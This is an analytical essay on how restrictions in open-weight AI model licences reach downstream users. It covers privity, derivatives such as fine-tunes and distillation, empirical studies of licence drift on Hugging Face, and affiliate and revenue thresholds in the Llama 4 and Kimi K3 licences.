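Open-weight models usually spread beyond their developers' own releases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 models on Hugging Face back to one IBM language model, granite-3.1. Eighteen descend from it directly, and the whole family spans five generations. A developer that wants a ban on covert surveillance to apply to the last generation of such a family has to bind people it has never dealt with.

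### How a restriction travels with the weights

A licence can reach later recipients in three ways. Under a direct licence, the developer offers the same terms to everyone who obtains the weights, so someone who gets a copy from a colleague still receives permission from the developer. Under a sublicence, the first recipient grants permission to the next one. A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model to include the original restrictions in their own agreement with the next recipient.

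Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is meant to bind each recipient directly. The licence is non-transferable and doesn't mention a right to sublicense. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, must supply a copy of the agreement, and the recipient supposedly accepts it "by using or distributing any portion or element" of the materials. The distributor doesn't have to obtain a click or a signature. A court that refuses to enforce terms merely posted on a website might also refuse to find agreement based on a text file in a folder of weights. Meta has a much stronger case against someone who clicked "I Accept" on its own site. If an engineer clicks with authority to act for her employer, the employer becomes the licensee.

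BigScience's Open RAIL-M combines a sublicence with a flow-down clause. It allows people to distribute the model "provided that" they include the use restrictions in any agreement that governs the model or its derivatives. BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* has the same sentence, which also requires distributors to notify subsequent users. The clause expressly covers companies that host the model for others, so their customers should find the restrictions in the terms of service even though they never receive the weights. The Federal Circuit read "provided that" as a condition in Jacobsen, so if copyright covers weights, a distributor who drops the restrictions infringes it.

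Under the Llama licence, any agreement the last user has is with Meta, which has a reason to enforce it, but that user may never have agreed to anything. Under Open RAIL-M, the last user may well have accepted a proper contract, but with a distributor who has little reason to enforce it and, as Mitchell noted, no clear duty to do so.

MIT and Apache 2.0 require redistributors to pass on only the licence text and notices, and neither restricts use. Someone who fine-tunes an Apache model can publish the result with a ban on military use, but the ban applies at most to that version. An arms manufacturer can fine-tune the original instead.

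Llama licences also apply different terms to people who receive the model inside a finished product. Suppose a phone maker had 900 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4. Because that is above the 700-million-user threshold, it would need Meta's permission to download the weights. If it instead bought a transcription app that a start-up had built on Llama 4, the threshold would not apply, because the phone maker would have received the model as part of an "integrated end user product". Meta does not define that phrase in the agreement, so it is unclear whether it covers, for example, a customisable chatbot that the buyer resells under its own name.

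This exemption lifts only the size threshold. The phone maker is still formally bound by the acceptable use policy, but may never have seen it if the start-up did not supply it. Meta's exclusion of EU companies from the multimodal Llama 4 models has a similar exception for end users of products that incorporate one, according to the copy of the policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, an online catalogue of licence texts. BigScience's flow-down clause is stricter because it covers any agreement that governs use of the model.

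### Privity and the unlicensed repost

Privity is the rule that a contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose Ana accepts Meta's Llama 4 licence, downloads the weights and uploads them to a file-sharing site without the agreement. Ben, who has never dealt with Meta, downloads her copy and uses it to write fake hotel reviews, which Meta's policy forbids. Ana has broken her contract by not supplying the agreement, but Ben hasn't broken one because he never made a contract with Meta.

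Meta could sue Ana, but it would struggle to show what loss the missing text file had caused. She hasn't written any fake reviews, and the licence allows the sharing itself. Henderson and Lemley discuss the same problem with model outputs. A developer may have a claim against the first user for passing them on in breach of the terms, or for acting in concert with a third party. But if that user is an individual or a small business, the claim does little to stop the third party.

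Open-source licences rely on copyright to bind people like Ben, but as Henderson and Lemley point out, the threat to withdraw permission has no force if nobody owns copyright in the weights. Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions that attach to an object or piece of software and bind whoever acquires it. However, they generally disfavour such restrictions, which would have nothing to attach to if weights are not property.

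A flow-down clause does not overcome privity either. If a company hosts a BigScience model and leaves the restrictions out of its customer terms, BigScience may have a claim against the company, but the customers have not agreed to the restrictions.

Ben has a weaker case if he once accepted the Llama 4 licence himself, perhaps to try a smaller version. The agreement covers all the Llama 4 models, not just one download, so his earlier promise probably extends to Ana's copy. Many companies that work with open-weight models will be in this position, and taking an unofficial copy would not help them much.

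### What counts as a derivative

Licences usually extend their restrictions to derivative models, but they define these differently. Open RAIL-M's definition, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, is exceptionally broad. It covers modifications, works based on the model, and any other model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" in order to make the new model perform similarly to the old one. The definition explicitly includes distillation. The version in the BLOOM licence, also in ScanCode LicenseDB, explicitly includes training on synthetic data generated by the model as well, so a new model can be a derivative of BLOOM even if it shares none of BLOOM's weights.

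The Llama 4 licence doesn't define "derivative works", and it has a separate rule for models trained on Llama's outputs. Anyone who distributes such a model must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the model "may not be based on or incorporate Llama", so its developer doesn't have to display the "Built with Llama" label. On that reading, nothing requires the new model's users to accept Meta's use policy. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred people from using any part of the models, including the outputs, to train another AI model, but Meta has allowed this with attribution since Llama 3.1.

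The US Copyright Act separately defines a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work, and courts require it to incorporate some of that work's protected expression. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, traces this limit to Baker v. Selden, an 1879 Supreme Court case which held that copyright in a book describing a bookkeeping system covered copying the book but not using the system. McCabe treats model weights, and the changes training makes to them, like the bookkeeping system. A model whose weights were influenced by another model is therefore a derivative work only if it contains protected expression from that model.

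Bracha (2024) argues that the derivative-work right should be narrower still, covering only versions of the same whole work in a different expressive medium, such as a film of a novel. A fine-tuned model is in the same medium as the original, so under this proposal the original model's developer would have to argue that the fine-tuner had copied the model rather than made a derivative of it.

Open RAIL-M defines a derivative by where a model came from and what its makers were trying to do, whereas copyright depends on what the model contains. A wider definition can't close this gap, because the definition is a term of the licence. It can extend what a licensee has promised, but it can't extend copyright to bind people who never accepted the licence. McCabe uses the term "contractual derivatives" for assets that are proprietary only because a contract makes them so, and urges courts to scrutinise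 such contracts more closely before enforcing them.

McCabe mainly discusses hosted services, where these contracts tend to favour the provider. In one example, a bank fine-tunes a hosted fraud-detection system on its own transactions. The contract gives the vendor all "derivatives and improvements", and the vendor later sells the improved system to the bank's competitors. The Llama 4 licence instead lets people own their modifications. A hosted provider also has far more control over what happens to a fine-tuned model, because the model stays on the provider's servers and strangers can't repost it.

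### From a compressed copy to an imitation

The further a model is from the original, the harder it is for the developer to enforce restrictions on its use. Any copyright claim in the five cases below depends on whether copyright covers weights at all.

The derivative closest to the original model is a compressed copy. To fit a model onto a laptop, people often quantise it, storing each weight with less precision, so that 0.7312 might become 0.73. Thirteen of the eighteen direct descendants of IBM's granite-3.1 were quantised versions. Almost every number in the file changes, but the result is still a copy in the way a low-resolution scan of a photograph is. Copyright would bind the person who made it and everyone who downloads it. Contract would bind the maker if he had accepted the licence, and any recipients who accept it in turn, but not a stranger who finds the file without its terms.

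A light fine-tune leaves most of what the model learned intact. The legal position is much the same as for an unmodified copy, except that the fine-tuner has also adapted the model. If the fine-tuner owns the changes, as the Llama 4 licence provides, later users may need permission from both the fine-tuner and Meta.

Many fine-tuners, however, publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users load on top of the original model. The adapter contains none of the developer's weights, so it probably isn't a derivative work on McCabe's account. Open RAIL-M's phrase "works based on the Model" is probably broad enough to include it, but that matters only if the person who made the adapter accepted the licence. The developer has another chance to bind the adapter's users, because they also need the original model and will see its licence if they download it from the official source.

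Someone can merge two models of the same design, for instance by averaging their weights. A weight of 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.6, so the merged model need not share any weight with either original. The person who merges them still has to copy both in full, and copyright would apply to that copying. It is less clear whether copyright would also apply to people who download only the merged model. A court could treat the merged model as an adaptation of both originals, since every weight in it is derived from theirs, but there is no good precedent.

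Someone who merges two models is bound by contract to both licences if he accepted both. The restrictions usually add up, so a merge of a non-commercial model with an Open RAIL-M model can't be used commercially or for anything the RAIL prohibits. Sometimes the two licences can't both be satisfied. If both required their own name to come first in the merged model's name, as Llama's does, he could not lawfully distribute the model under any name. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative, so these problems come up less often than those with fine-tunes.

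The fourth case is a company that starts from somebody else's weights and then uses most of the total computing power for its own further training, as the coding-tool company Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Neither Open RAIL-M nor the Llama 4 licence sets a share of computing power above which the obligations lapse. Open RAIL-M covers models "initialized" from the original weights, and Llama's naming rule covers any model created or improved using Llama. If the company accepted such a licence, it has to comply, however much further training it did.

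Copyright is less certain here. The company copied the whole original file and needed permission to do so, even if the final weights look nothing like the first ones. In the United States it could plead fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Henderson and Lemley regard training a new model on an older one's weights or outputs as the kind of transformative use that AI companies claim for their own training on other people's work. A claim against the company's customers would be harder because they have copied only the final model. The developer would have to show that that model still contains protected material from the original, and courts have no established way to compare two lists of billions of numbers.

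Distillation is the case furthest from copying. The developer of a new model (the student) trains it to imitate answers collected from an existing model (the teacher). The student contains none of the teacher's weights, and the teacher's developer generally does not own the answers, so copyright doesn't cover distillation. Even if the answers included protected text, infringement would be hard to prove. A copyright owner must show both access to the work and substantial similarity in the output, which becomes harder when each model learns from the outputs of the one before (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026).

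That leaves a contract claim against whoever queried the teacher model, and a developer can easily have someone else do the querying. Henderson and Lemley describe a user who runs queries for a third party that wants to imitate the model. The third party has not agreed to the terms, and the user may not have broken them, because AI companies generally let people share outputs. A developer can also train on a rival's outputs without knowing it, because data annotators and other users add unlabelled model outputs to public datasets.

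A claim may fail even when the breach is direct. In the United States, a ban on distillation is open to the pre-emption objection, and precedents conflict on reverse engineering, the closest equivalent for ordinary software. The Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a contractual ban on decompiling in Vault v. Quaid (1988), but the Federal Circuit enforced a similar ban in Bowers v. Baystate (2003), over a dissent arguing that this nullified the fair use defence. According to McCabe, the split leaves the enforceability of such terms uncertain.

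Hosted providers can see which accounts send suspicious numbers of queries and close those accounts. The distillation accusations that American companies have made against Chinese firms concern hosted models. The publisher of an open-weight model can't see the queries. Meta confirms that it has no access to a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless somebody sends or publishes them.

A distilled model does not have to carry its teacher's restrictions, even when the same company makes both. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse but released it under Apache 2.0, without the acceptable use policy that applies to the larger Muse Spark Open. Meta is entitled to do this with its own models, but the example shows that we can't assume a developer wants the restrictions on a powerful model to cover its smaller imitators.

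### What happens to licence terms in practice

Laufer and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether terms survive from one model to the next. They collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, used the "base model" tags that uploaders add to link each derivative to its parent, and compared licence labels across 320,065 parent-child pairs. The label changed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000.

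Among the twenty most common licences, the researchers identified 140 pairs in which models changed from one licence to the other more often than the reverse. The single ranking that best fitted these directions, from upstream to downstream, matched 132 of the 140 and placed Gemma, two Llama licences and two RAILs at the upstream end. Models under the Gemma licence, which required distributors to pass on the agreement and forbade uses such as sexual chatbots, changed most often to Apache 2.0 and MIT.

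The overall drift is towards fewer restrictions on use, but the ranking doesn't run steadily from strict to permissive. One non-commercial licence and one RAIL come after Apache 2.0, and several licences at the downstream end are copyleft, meaning they require derivatives to stay under the same terms. Some of the label changes may also be lawful. For example, a developer who fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model can usually release the result under Apache 2.0 if they keep the original notice.

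Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and social pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, but carelessness could also explain some of the pattern. They found that a derivative's model card, the page documenting it, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. Someone who lets a tool write the documentation may not have thought much about the licence. The study can include only derivatives whose uploaders tagged the parent model. Someone hiding a model's origin would omit the tag, so the data probably miss the most deliberate cases.

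A changed licence label does not show that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose. If a teacher fine-tunes a Gemma model to mark spelling tests and uploads it under an MIT licence, he has probably broken the duty to pass on the Gemma agreement, but marking spelling tests is not a forbidden use. A fraudster can also misuse a model without changing its label.

The MIT label also does not release anyone from the Gemma terms, because the teacher had no right to remove Google's restrictions. A company that had accepted those terms for the same weights would remain bound. Someone who had never accepted them would be in Ben's position, and the MIT label would not help if copyright covers the weights.

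Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences one step further, into applications. They gathered records for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to April 2025 and selected 9,112 popular models. They then searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for Python files that mentioned those models, and kept the 136,375 projects whose code loaded one. They used a scanning tool to identify each project's licences and compared them with the model's.

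A study of 362,424 links between a model and an application classified 128,568 of them, or 35.5%, as licence violations. In 84.9% of these violations, the model had a licence written specifically for machine learning, the category that includes behavioural use clauses, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from such models led to an application with the same kind of licence. The researchers conclude that developers treat restricted models like ordinary software libraries and ignore their terms.

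The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers define a violation. They treat most machine-learning licences as requiring applications to include the original terms, and count a permissively licensed application as a conflict. For the same links, the rate was 3.2% under the compatibility rules behind the EU's licensing tool and 1.1% under rules from an earlier academic study. They argue that these older rules are too lenient because they were written for conventional software and do not account for behavioural clauses. This criticism is fair, but the researchers' own rules seem too strict.

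Suppose a student writes a note-taking program that downloads a Llama model from Hugging Face when it starts, and publishes her code under the MIT licence. Her project contains no weights, and the MIT licence covers only her code. People who run the program get Llama under Meta's licence. She may have neglected a duty to mention Llama's terms, but she hasn't relicensed the model. Jewitt and colleagues report that 81.5% of projects that use proprietary API services have permissive licences, and it would be odd to conclude that those projects had relicensed the hosted models. The study is good evidence that application developers seldom pass on model terms, but much weaker evidence that they have broken those terms a third of the time.

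The figure of about 15% from Laufer and colleagues is a better guide to how often a restriction disappears from the weights themselves, because it compares models with models. It is still a rough guide, since it counts every change of label, not just those that remove a restriction.

Labels can also stay the same while the licence text is missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) checked whether projects included the documents that their labels imply. The study built 124,278 chains, each from a dataset through a model to an application, and focused on the 28,724 in which all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% did not include the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. The figures for datasets were similar, but 74.2% of the applications had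 both.

Large companies did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documents. The researchers attribute the difference between models and applications partly to the design of the two websites. GitHub users expect to find a licence file at the top of a project, while Hugging Face users usually choose a licence by filling in a field on the model card.

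Even when a model came with the documents, applications seldom passed them on. The researchers found 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, and only 121 of the applications (5.75%) reproduced the model's copyright notice. Some of the others, like the student's program, may not have needed to, because they fetched the model without redistributing it.

This audit covered only permissive licences, where a missing text file usually does little harm because the developer was happy for people to use the model. But the same website also hosts restricted models, whose developers depend far more on the licence text. Under the Llama 4 licence, the copy of the agreement that accompanies the weights is the only notice a later recipient is likely to get. If uploaders omit it as often as the audit found for permissive licences, most people who get Llama 4 from an unofficial repository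 will never have seen the terms that Meta says they accepted.

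## Affiliates, control and revenue thresholds

A corporate group can try to avoid a licence term by having one company obtain the weights while another does what the licence restricts, or by dividing its business so that no single company crosses a threshold. How well this works depends partly on company law and partly on which companies the licence counts as affiliates.

### Which company is bound

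The law treats a company as a separate person from its owners. In the leading English case, Salomon v Salomon (1897), Aron Salomon, a boot maker, had sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. The company failed, and the House of Lords held that he did not have to pay its debts. In a corporate group, each parent and subsidiary is likewise a separate person with its own debts and contracts. If a subsidiary accepts a licence that forbids covert surveillance, its parent and sister companies have not agreed to that restriction.

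A parent company gains little from having a subsidiary accept the licence if the parent wants to run an open-weight model itself, because it must make its own copy, which requires permission if copyright covers the weights. It gains more if it only wants the model's output. Suppose a subsidiary accepts the licence and uses the model to transcribe recorded phone calls, which the licence allows. The parent then searches the transcripts for employees trying to organise a union. The developer might have a claim against the subsidiary if the subsidiary knew about the plan and the use restriction covers helping others. It has no obvious contract claim against the parent, which never held the weights or accepted the terms.

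The law of agency sometimes fills this gap. A contract binds a company if somebody made it on that company's behalf, with its consent and under its control. If the parent told the subsidiary to download the weights for the parent's own surveillance project, a court could treat the parent as a party to the licence. Owning the subsidiary's shares is not enough to prove agency, since most subsidiaries do business on their own behalf.

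Courts can also disregard the separation between companies, which is called piercing the corporate veil. The US Supreme Court set out the limits in United States v. Bestfoods (1998). The government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had run. The Court held that ownership and shared directors did not make the parent liable. The government had to show either that the facts justified piercing the veil or that the parent had operated the plant itself. Piercing the veil generally requires near-total control combined with fraud or similar abuse. The Court sent the case back partly because a manager who worked only for the parent had apparently played a large role in the plant's environmental affairs.

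Bestfoods concerned an environmental statute, but its second route, direct liability for the parent's own acts, suits AI models well. If the parent's own engineers set up the servers and run the model in the subsidiary's name, the developer can argue, without piercing the corporate veil, that the parent is using the weights.

English courts are stricter. In Prest v Petrodel (2013), Lord Sumption confined veil-piercing to people who deliberately evade an existing legal obligation by putting a company they control in the way. In Gilford Motor v Horne (1933), for example, Horne had promised not to solicit his former employer's customers, then set up a company to solicit them for him. The court issued an injunction against both Horne and the company.

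The order of events therefore matters in England. A company that accepts a model licence and then creates a shell to do what it promised not to do looks like Horne. But if a group creates the subsidiary first and only the subsidiary accepts the licence, the rest of the group has no earlier promise to evade. In Adams v Cape Industries (1990), the Court of Appeal accepted that a group may arrange its companies so that future liabilities fall on one of them.

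Studies of American cases give a rough idea of how often attempts to pierce the corporate veil succeed. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 reported decisions and found that courts pierced in around 40%. The rate was higher in contract cases (about 42%) than in tort cases (about 31%), even though people who sign contracts can usually check whom they are dealing with. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) covered 2,908 cases and found an overall rate of just under half, with almost no difference between contract and tort. John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) looked only at attempts to reach a parent company through its subsidiary and found that about one in five succeeded.

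Matheson's figure is the most relevant to a dispute with a large technology group, because Thompson and Oh also counted small companies whose owners had mixed the firm's money with their own. Even one in five may overstate a developer's chances, since big groups have lawyers who keep the records and bank accounts separate. But these studies cover only reported decisions, and the clearest abuses may settle before a judge rules. Either way, a developer can't rely on piercing the veil and has to address corporate groups in the licence itself.

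### What counts as an affiliate

A developer can use a licence to try to control what a licensee's affiliates do, or can count the affiliates' revenue when deciding whether the licensee qualifies for free use. Counting revenue is much easier because it requires no agreement with the rest of the group, just as a university can base a student's grant on her parents' income without a contract with them.

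This helps with scale thresholds but not with bans on harmful use. A licence can make the licensee promise that its affiliates won't use the model for surveillance. A parent that makes this promise can enforce it on its subsidiaries, but a subsidiary can't make its parent comply. The developer could sue the subsidiary for the parent's conduct, but the subsidiary may have few assets, and the parent can continue the surveillance.

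Contracts and statutes define "affiliate" in several ways. The simplest test is majority ownership, under which two companies are affiliates if one owns more than 50% of the other or the same parent owns more than 50% of both. Anthropic uses a 50% line in its ownership rule for hosted Claude models. The test is easy to check against a share register, but an owner can avoid it by holding exactly 50%.

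A second definition is based on the power to control. California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI developers, defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. Under that law, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. US securities rules use almost the same definition of an affiliate, and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. This test can cover someone who holds 30% of the shares and appoints most of the board. It is also harder to apply, because the shareholder agreements and loan contracts that may give someone control are usually private.

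Other documents leave the word undefined, so a court has to work out what the parties meant. It would probably start from the ordinary legal meaning and might borrow a statutory test for difficult cases. The choice of test matters because the tests differ. Delaware's law on hostile takeovers, for instance, presumes that someone with 20% of a company's voting stock controls it unless there is evidence to the contrary.

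Companies also acquire new affiliates after accepting a licence. New York's highest court dealt with a similar problem in Ellington v. EMI Music (2014). In 1961 the composer Duke Ellington and a music publisher agreed to split the publisher's net revenue from foreign sales equally. The contract defined the publisher to include several named companies and "any other affiliate". Decades later the publisher belonged to EMI, which collected foreign royalties through its own companies. Those companies kept half and passed on the rest. Ellington's grandson argued that they were affiliates too, so EMI had to count their half as revenue to be shared. The court disagreed, saying that "affiliate" covered only affiliates that existed when the parties made the contract, unless the contract explicitly included future ones.

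The Ellington reading could leave a large gap in a model licence. If a small host downloads a model in August and a group with $500 million in revenue buys the host the following March, the new parent would not count because it was not an affiliate in August. The developer could answer that a revenue test measured over time is forward-looking, unlike the definition in Ellington's contract. It could also wait until the host downloads a newer version, when the parent would be an existing affiliate. Both responses are reasonable, but a few extra words in the licence to cover future affiliates would make them unnecessary.

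### How the Kimi K3 threshold works

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires some licensees to obtain a separate agreement for any commercial use of K3 or anything derived from it. The requirement applies if the licensee or any affiliate runs a Model as a Service business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any consecutive 12 months. The licence does not define "affiliate".

All of the group's revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. The Model as a Service business doesn't have to involve K3, because the definition refers to language models in general. For example, a supermarket chain might have $900 million in sales and a small software subsidiary that earns $200,000 a year selling API access to another model. The chain would need Moonshot's agreement to use K3 to suggest recipes in its shopping app, but only because it owns the subsidiary.

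Measuring revenue over "any" consecutive 12 months is stricter than measuring it by calendar year. A host that starts in July 2026 and earns $1.8 million a month reaches $19.8 million after eleven months and passes the $20 million threshold in June 2027. A test based on the previous calendar year, like the one in SB 53, would count only $10.8 million for 2026 and would not cover the host until January 2028. But "any" also sets no end date. Read literally, it means a company that earned $25 million in 2019 and now earns $3 million is still over the threshold. Moonshot probably meant to cover growing companies quickly and did not think about shrinking ones.

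There are four exceptions:

- **Relaying.** A business that only passes requests to "models hosted by others" is not providing Model as a Service. 
- **Embedded products.** The definition also leaves out end-user products that confine the model to specific features or "harnesses", meaning the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. An accounting program with a button that explains invoices is a clear example. A coding assistant probably qualifies too, however much it earns, though a service that lets customers write their own instructions and choose the model's settings would be harder to classify.
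- **Internal use.** A company above the threshold may use K3 without an agreement if it doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A bank could summarise its own meetings with K3, but a letter to a customer that K3 drafted is an output that a third party receives.
- **Official routes.** The threshold does not apply to K3 accessed through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". The licence does not explain how a host becomes certified.

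The missing definition of "affiliate" also affects the exceptions. Many corporate groups have one company that runs computer systems for the others. If that company runs K3 for its sister companies, the use is internal only if they are not third parties. They are separate legal persons, which suggests that they are third parties, but the purpose of the exception suggests otherwise.

Meta's Llama 4 licence sets a threshold of 700 million monthly active users, which covers products offered by or for the licensee or its affiliates. Like the licence discussed above, it doesn't define "affiliate". Meta measures the threshold only once, on the version's release date, using the number of users in the previous calendar month. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so the relevant month is March 2025. A company that had 650 million users that month can later grow to a billion and keep its licence.

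A fixed date for counting users makes restructuring fairly pointless. Moving products between companies afterwards can't change the earlier user numbers, and a subsidiary that a large company sets up later still has that company as an affiliate. Meta gave up the chance to charge companies that grow later, which suggests it mainly wanted to keep the weights from a handful of existing rivals. Moonshot wants a share of a market that is still growing, so a fixed date would serve it badly.

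The display rule in the earlier Kimi K2 licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, doesn't mention affiliates. Its limits, including $20 million in monthly revenue, apply to products or services rather than to companies. A company earning $24 million a month from one product could sell it under two brands, each earning $12 million, and argue that neither qualifies. Few would bother, since the rule only requires them to display a name. K3 keeps a version of this rule and adds a new, far lower threshold. To reach K2's revenue limit, a product had to earn at the rate of $240 million a year, whereas for K3 $20 million across the whole group is enough if any member of the group sells model access.

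### Restructuring to stay below $20 million

In a hypothetical group, a parent company, Grove, wholly owns Alder and Birch. Alder hosts K3 for paying customers and has $12 million in annual revenue. Birch sells accounting software and has $15 million. Neither exceeds $20 million, so if the threshold applied only to the licensee's own revenue, Alder could host K3 without an agreement. But the clause includes affiliates' revenue, which brings the total to $27 million, and Alder needs one. Birch would also need an agreement to build K3 into its software, because its affiliate runs a Model as a Service business. The licence doesn't define "affiliate", but sister companies under one parent would qualify under any sensible definition.

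Whether the group exceeds the threshold could still depend on the accounting method. Suppose $8 million of Birch's revenue is rent that Alder pays it for servers. Consolidated accounts, which present a group as if it were one company, leave out sales between its members, so the group's revenue would be $19 million, just below the threshold. The licence refers to "aggregate revenue", which could mean the total with or without those sales.

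Suppose Grove sells half of Alder to Larch, an unrelated company, and the two run it as a 50/50 joint venture. Under a majority-ownership test, Alder no longer has a parent, so its $12 million is counted alone. Under a power-to-control test, the result depends on the shareholders' agreement. If Grove appoints the chief executive or has a casting vote, it controls Alder and the total is $27 million again. If each owner can only block the other, a court applying American tests may find that neither has control, but EU merger law treats a veto over the budget and business plan as joint control, which would add Larch's revenue as well. Nobody can be sure which approach a court would take under the K3 licence.

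Grove might find this worthwhile. If Alder makes a profit of 20% on its revenue, half of that profit is $1.2 million a year, and Larch would have to pay for that share. A fee of 30% of revenue, the most Moonshot has reportedly asked for, would cost Alder $3.6 million a year, which is more than its profit. A smaller percentage would cost less, but a group close to the threshold would still have a reason to think about its structure.

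Grove could instead sell Alder completely to an independent buyer with no other business. Alder would then be a $12 million company on every test. There is no good reason to object, since Grove has given up the business and Alder really is small. The only doubt is whether Alder must still count Grove's and Birch's revenue from the months before the sale that fall within the 12-month window, because the licence does not say.

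Grove might instead sell the shares only on paper, transferring them to a former employee but keeping the right to buy them back for a dollar, choose the directors and collect the profits as "consulting fees". A majority-ownership test would miss this, but a control test that includes contracts would catch it if Moonshot saw the contracts. Such arrangements are quite common. Chinese internet companies have used them for decades to let foreign investors control businesses in which Chinese law restricts foreign ownership.

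### A large seller and many small hosts

The relay exception allows a more ambitious structure, in which a large front company signs up customers, bills them and forwards every request to small independent hosts that run K3. The front company is not in the Model as a Service business because it relays requests to models hosted by others. Each host is in that business but keeps its revenue at $20 million or less, so neither the front company nor the hosts need an agreement with Moonshot.

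Relaying requests is an ordinary business. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, offered K3 from seven hosts as soon as the weights came out. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process) and $15 per million output tokens. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), distinguishes resellers, which earn the difference between the wholesale and retail price, from hosts, which install the weights on their own processors and bear the cost of every request. The K3 licence makes roughly the same distinction.

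A front company can take this only so far, because no host may earn more than $20 million a year. If the hosts together earn $200 million a year, there must be at least ten of them, and ten are enough only if each earns exactly $20 million from K3 hosting and has no other income. If each also earns $8 million from other work, it can supply only $12 million of K3 hosting, so the front company needs 17. For $2 billion of hosting, it would need at least 100.

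Renting the hardware is easier than keeping the hosts small and independent. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors) for K3, according to *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 字母榜. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour each, 64 accelerators cost about $2.2 million a year, roughly a ninth of the $20 million a host may earn. Each host must turn away business as it nears that limit, and none can join a larger group. If the front company lends the hosts money, sets their prices and takes all their capacity, Moonshot can argue that it controls them by contract and that they are all affiliates. Moonshot could also argue that the hosts act as the front company's agents, which would make the front company the real host.

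A medium-sized reseller could probably manage a dozen such hosts. Doing so would be absurd for a company like Amazon, which already owns the data centres and sells model access through them.

Large platforms do offer K3 through other companies, though not small ones. Microsoft's Azure customers could get K3 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, by 30 July 2026, three days after the weights came out, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). For the later K3.1 Pro, Fireworks provides the computing infrastructure, and Microsoft's Foundry platform handles deployment and governance (Microsoft, 2026). If Fireworks is a certified partner, the K3 licence exempts its customers' use. If it is not, it is debatable whether a platform that manages deployment is "merely" relaying requests.

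A cloud company can also rent out machines and leave the hosting to its customers. At K3's release, Google Cloud offered one-click templates for deploying the model. A hospital that uses one to run K3 for its own staff is the licensee, and its use is internal. It is less clear whether Google, which sells access to many models and earns far more than $20 million, "uses" K3 commercially by supplying the template. This route suits only customers who can pay for their own cluster, but they are also the ones who spend the most.

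### What better drafting would cost

Moonshot could close most of these gaps with a few more sentences. Each would also affect companies that are not trying to avoid anything.

| Gap | Wording that would close it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue divided between sister companies | Count affiliates' revenue, as K3 already does | A tiny host needs permission because its parent sells something unrelated |
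| 50/50 joint venture | Treat a 50% stake, or a veto over the budget, as control | A small venture must add the revenue of both its owners |
| Sale on paper | Define control to include contracts and options | Companies need a lawyer to review loans and supply agreements |
| Parent acquired after the download | Cover affiliates "from time to time" | A start-up can lose its free licence on the day somebody buys it |
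| Sales between affiliates, or revenue from long ago | Use consolidated revenue for the most recent 12 months | Very little; shrinking companies benefit |
| Front company relaying to small hosts | Count revenue from selling access to K3, whoever hosts it | Small resellers stay free, but all resellers must track K3 sales separately |

A definition based on control, combined with consolidated revenue, would achieve the most for the effort involved. International accounting standards already require most parent companies to decide which businesses they control and to publish combined figures for them. If a licence used the same test, these groups could use a figure they already have and an auditor has usually checked. Smaller private groups often don't prepare consolidated accounts, but many of them have revenue well below $20 million.

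Lowering the ownership line would be a mistake. If Moonshot presumed control at 20%, as Delaware does for takeovers, a start-up with $3 million in revenue would cross the threshold as soon as a large cloud company bought a quarter of it. The start-up could try to prove that the investor has no control, but that might cost more than the model is worth to it. Many AI start-ups have such investors, but no one has reported a company using an elaborate joint venture to escape a model licence.

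The relay exception is the hardest to fix. Without it, services like OpenRouter would have to negotiate with Moonshot over usage the host may already be paying for. Counting only K3 sales, as in the table, avoids some of this, but the licence would also have to prevent Moonshot from charging twice for the same request.

Terms for hosted access don't need such careful drafting, because a provider can ask who owns a customer before opening the account and close it if the answers look wrong. If the provider makes a mistake, the customer has to challenge the decision. A licensee that downloads the weights decides for itself whether it has affiliates, and usually tells no one.

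### Moonshot's deals with cloud companies

The threshold only requires large hosts to reach an agreement, and the licence sets no price. As 腾讯科技 points out, Moonshot does not automatically receive 30% when a host passes $20 million.

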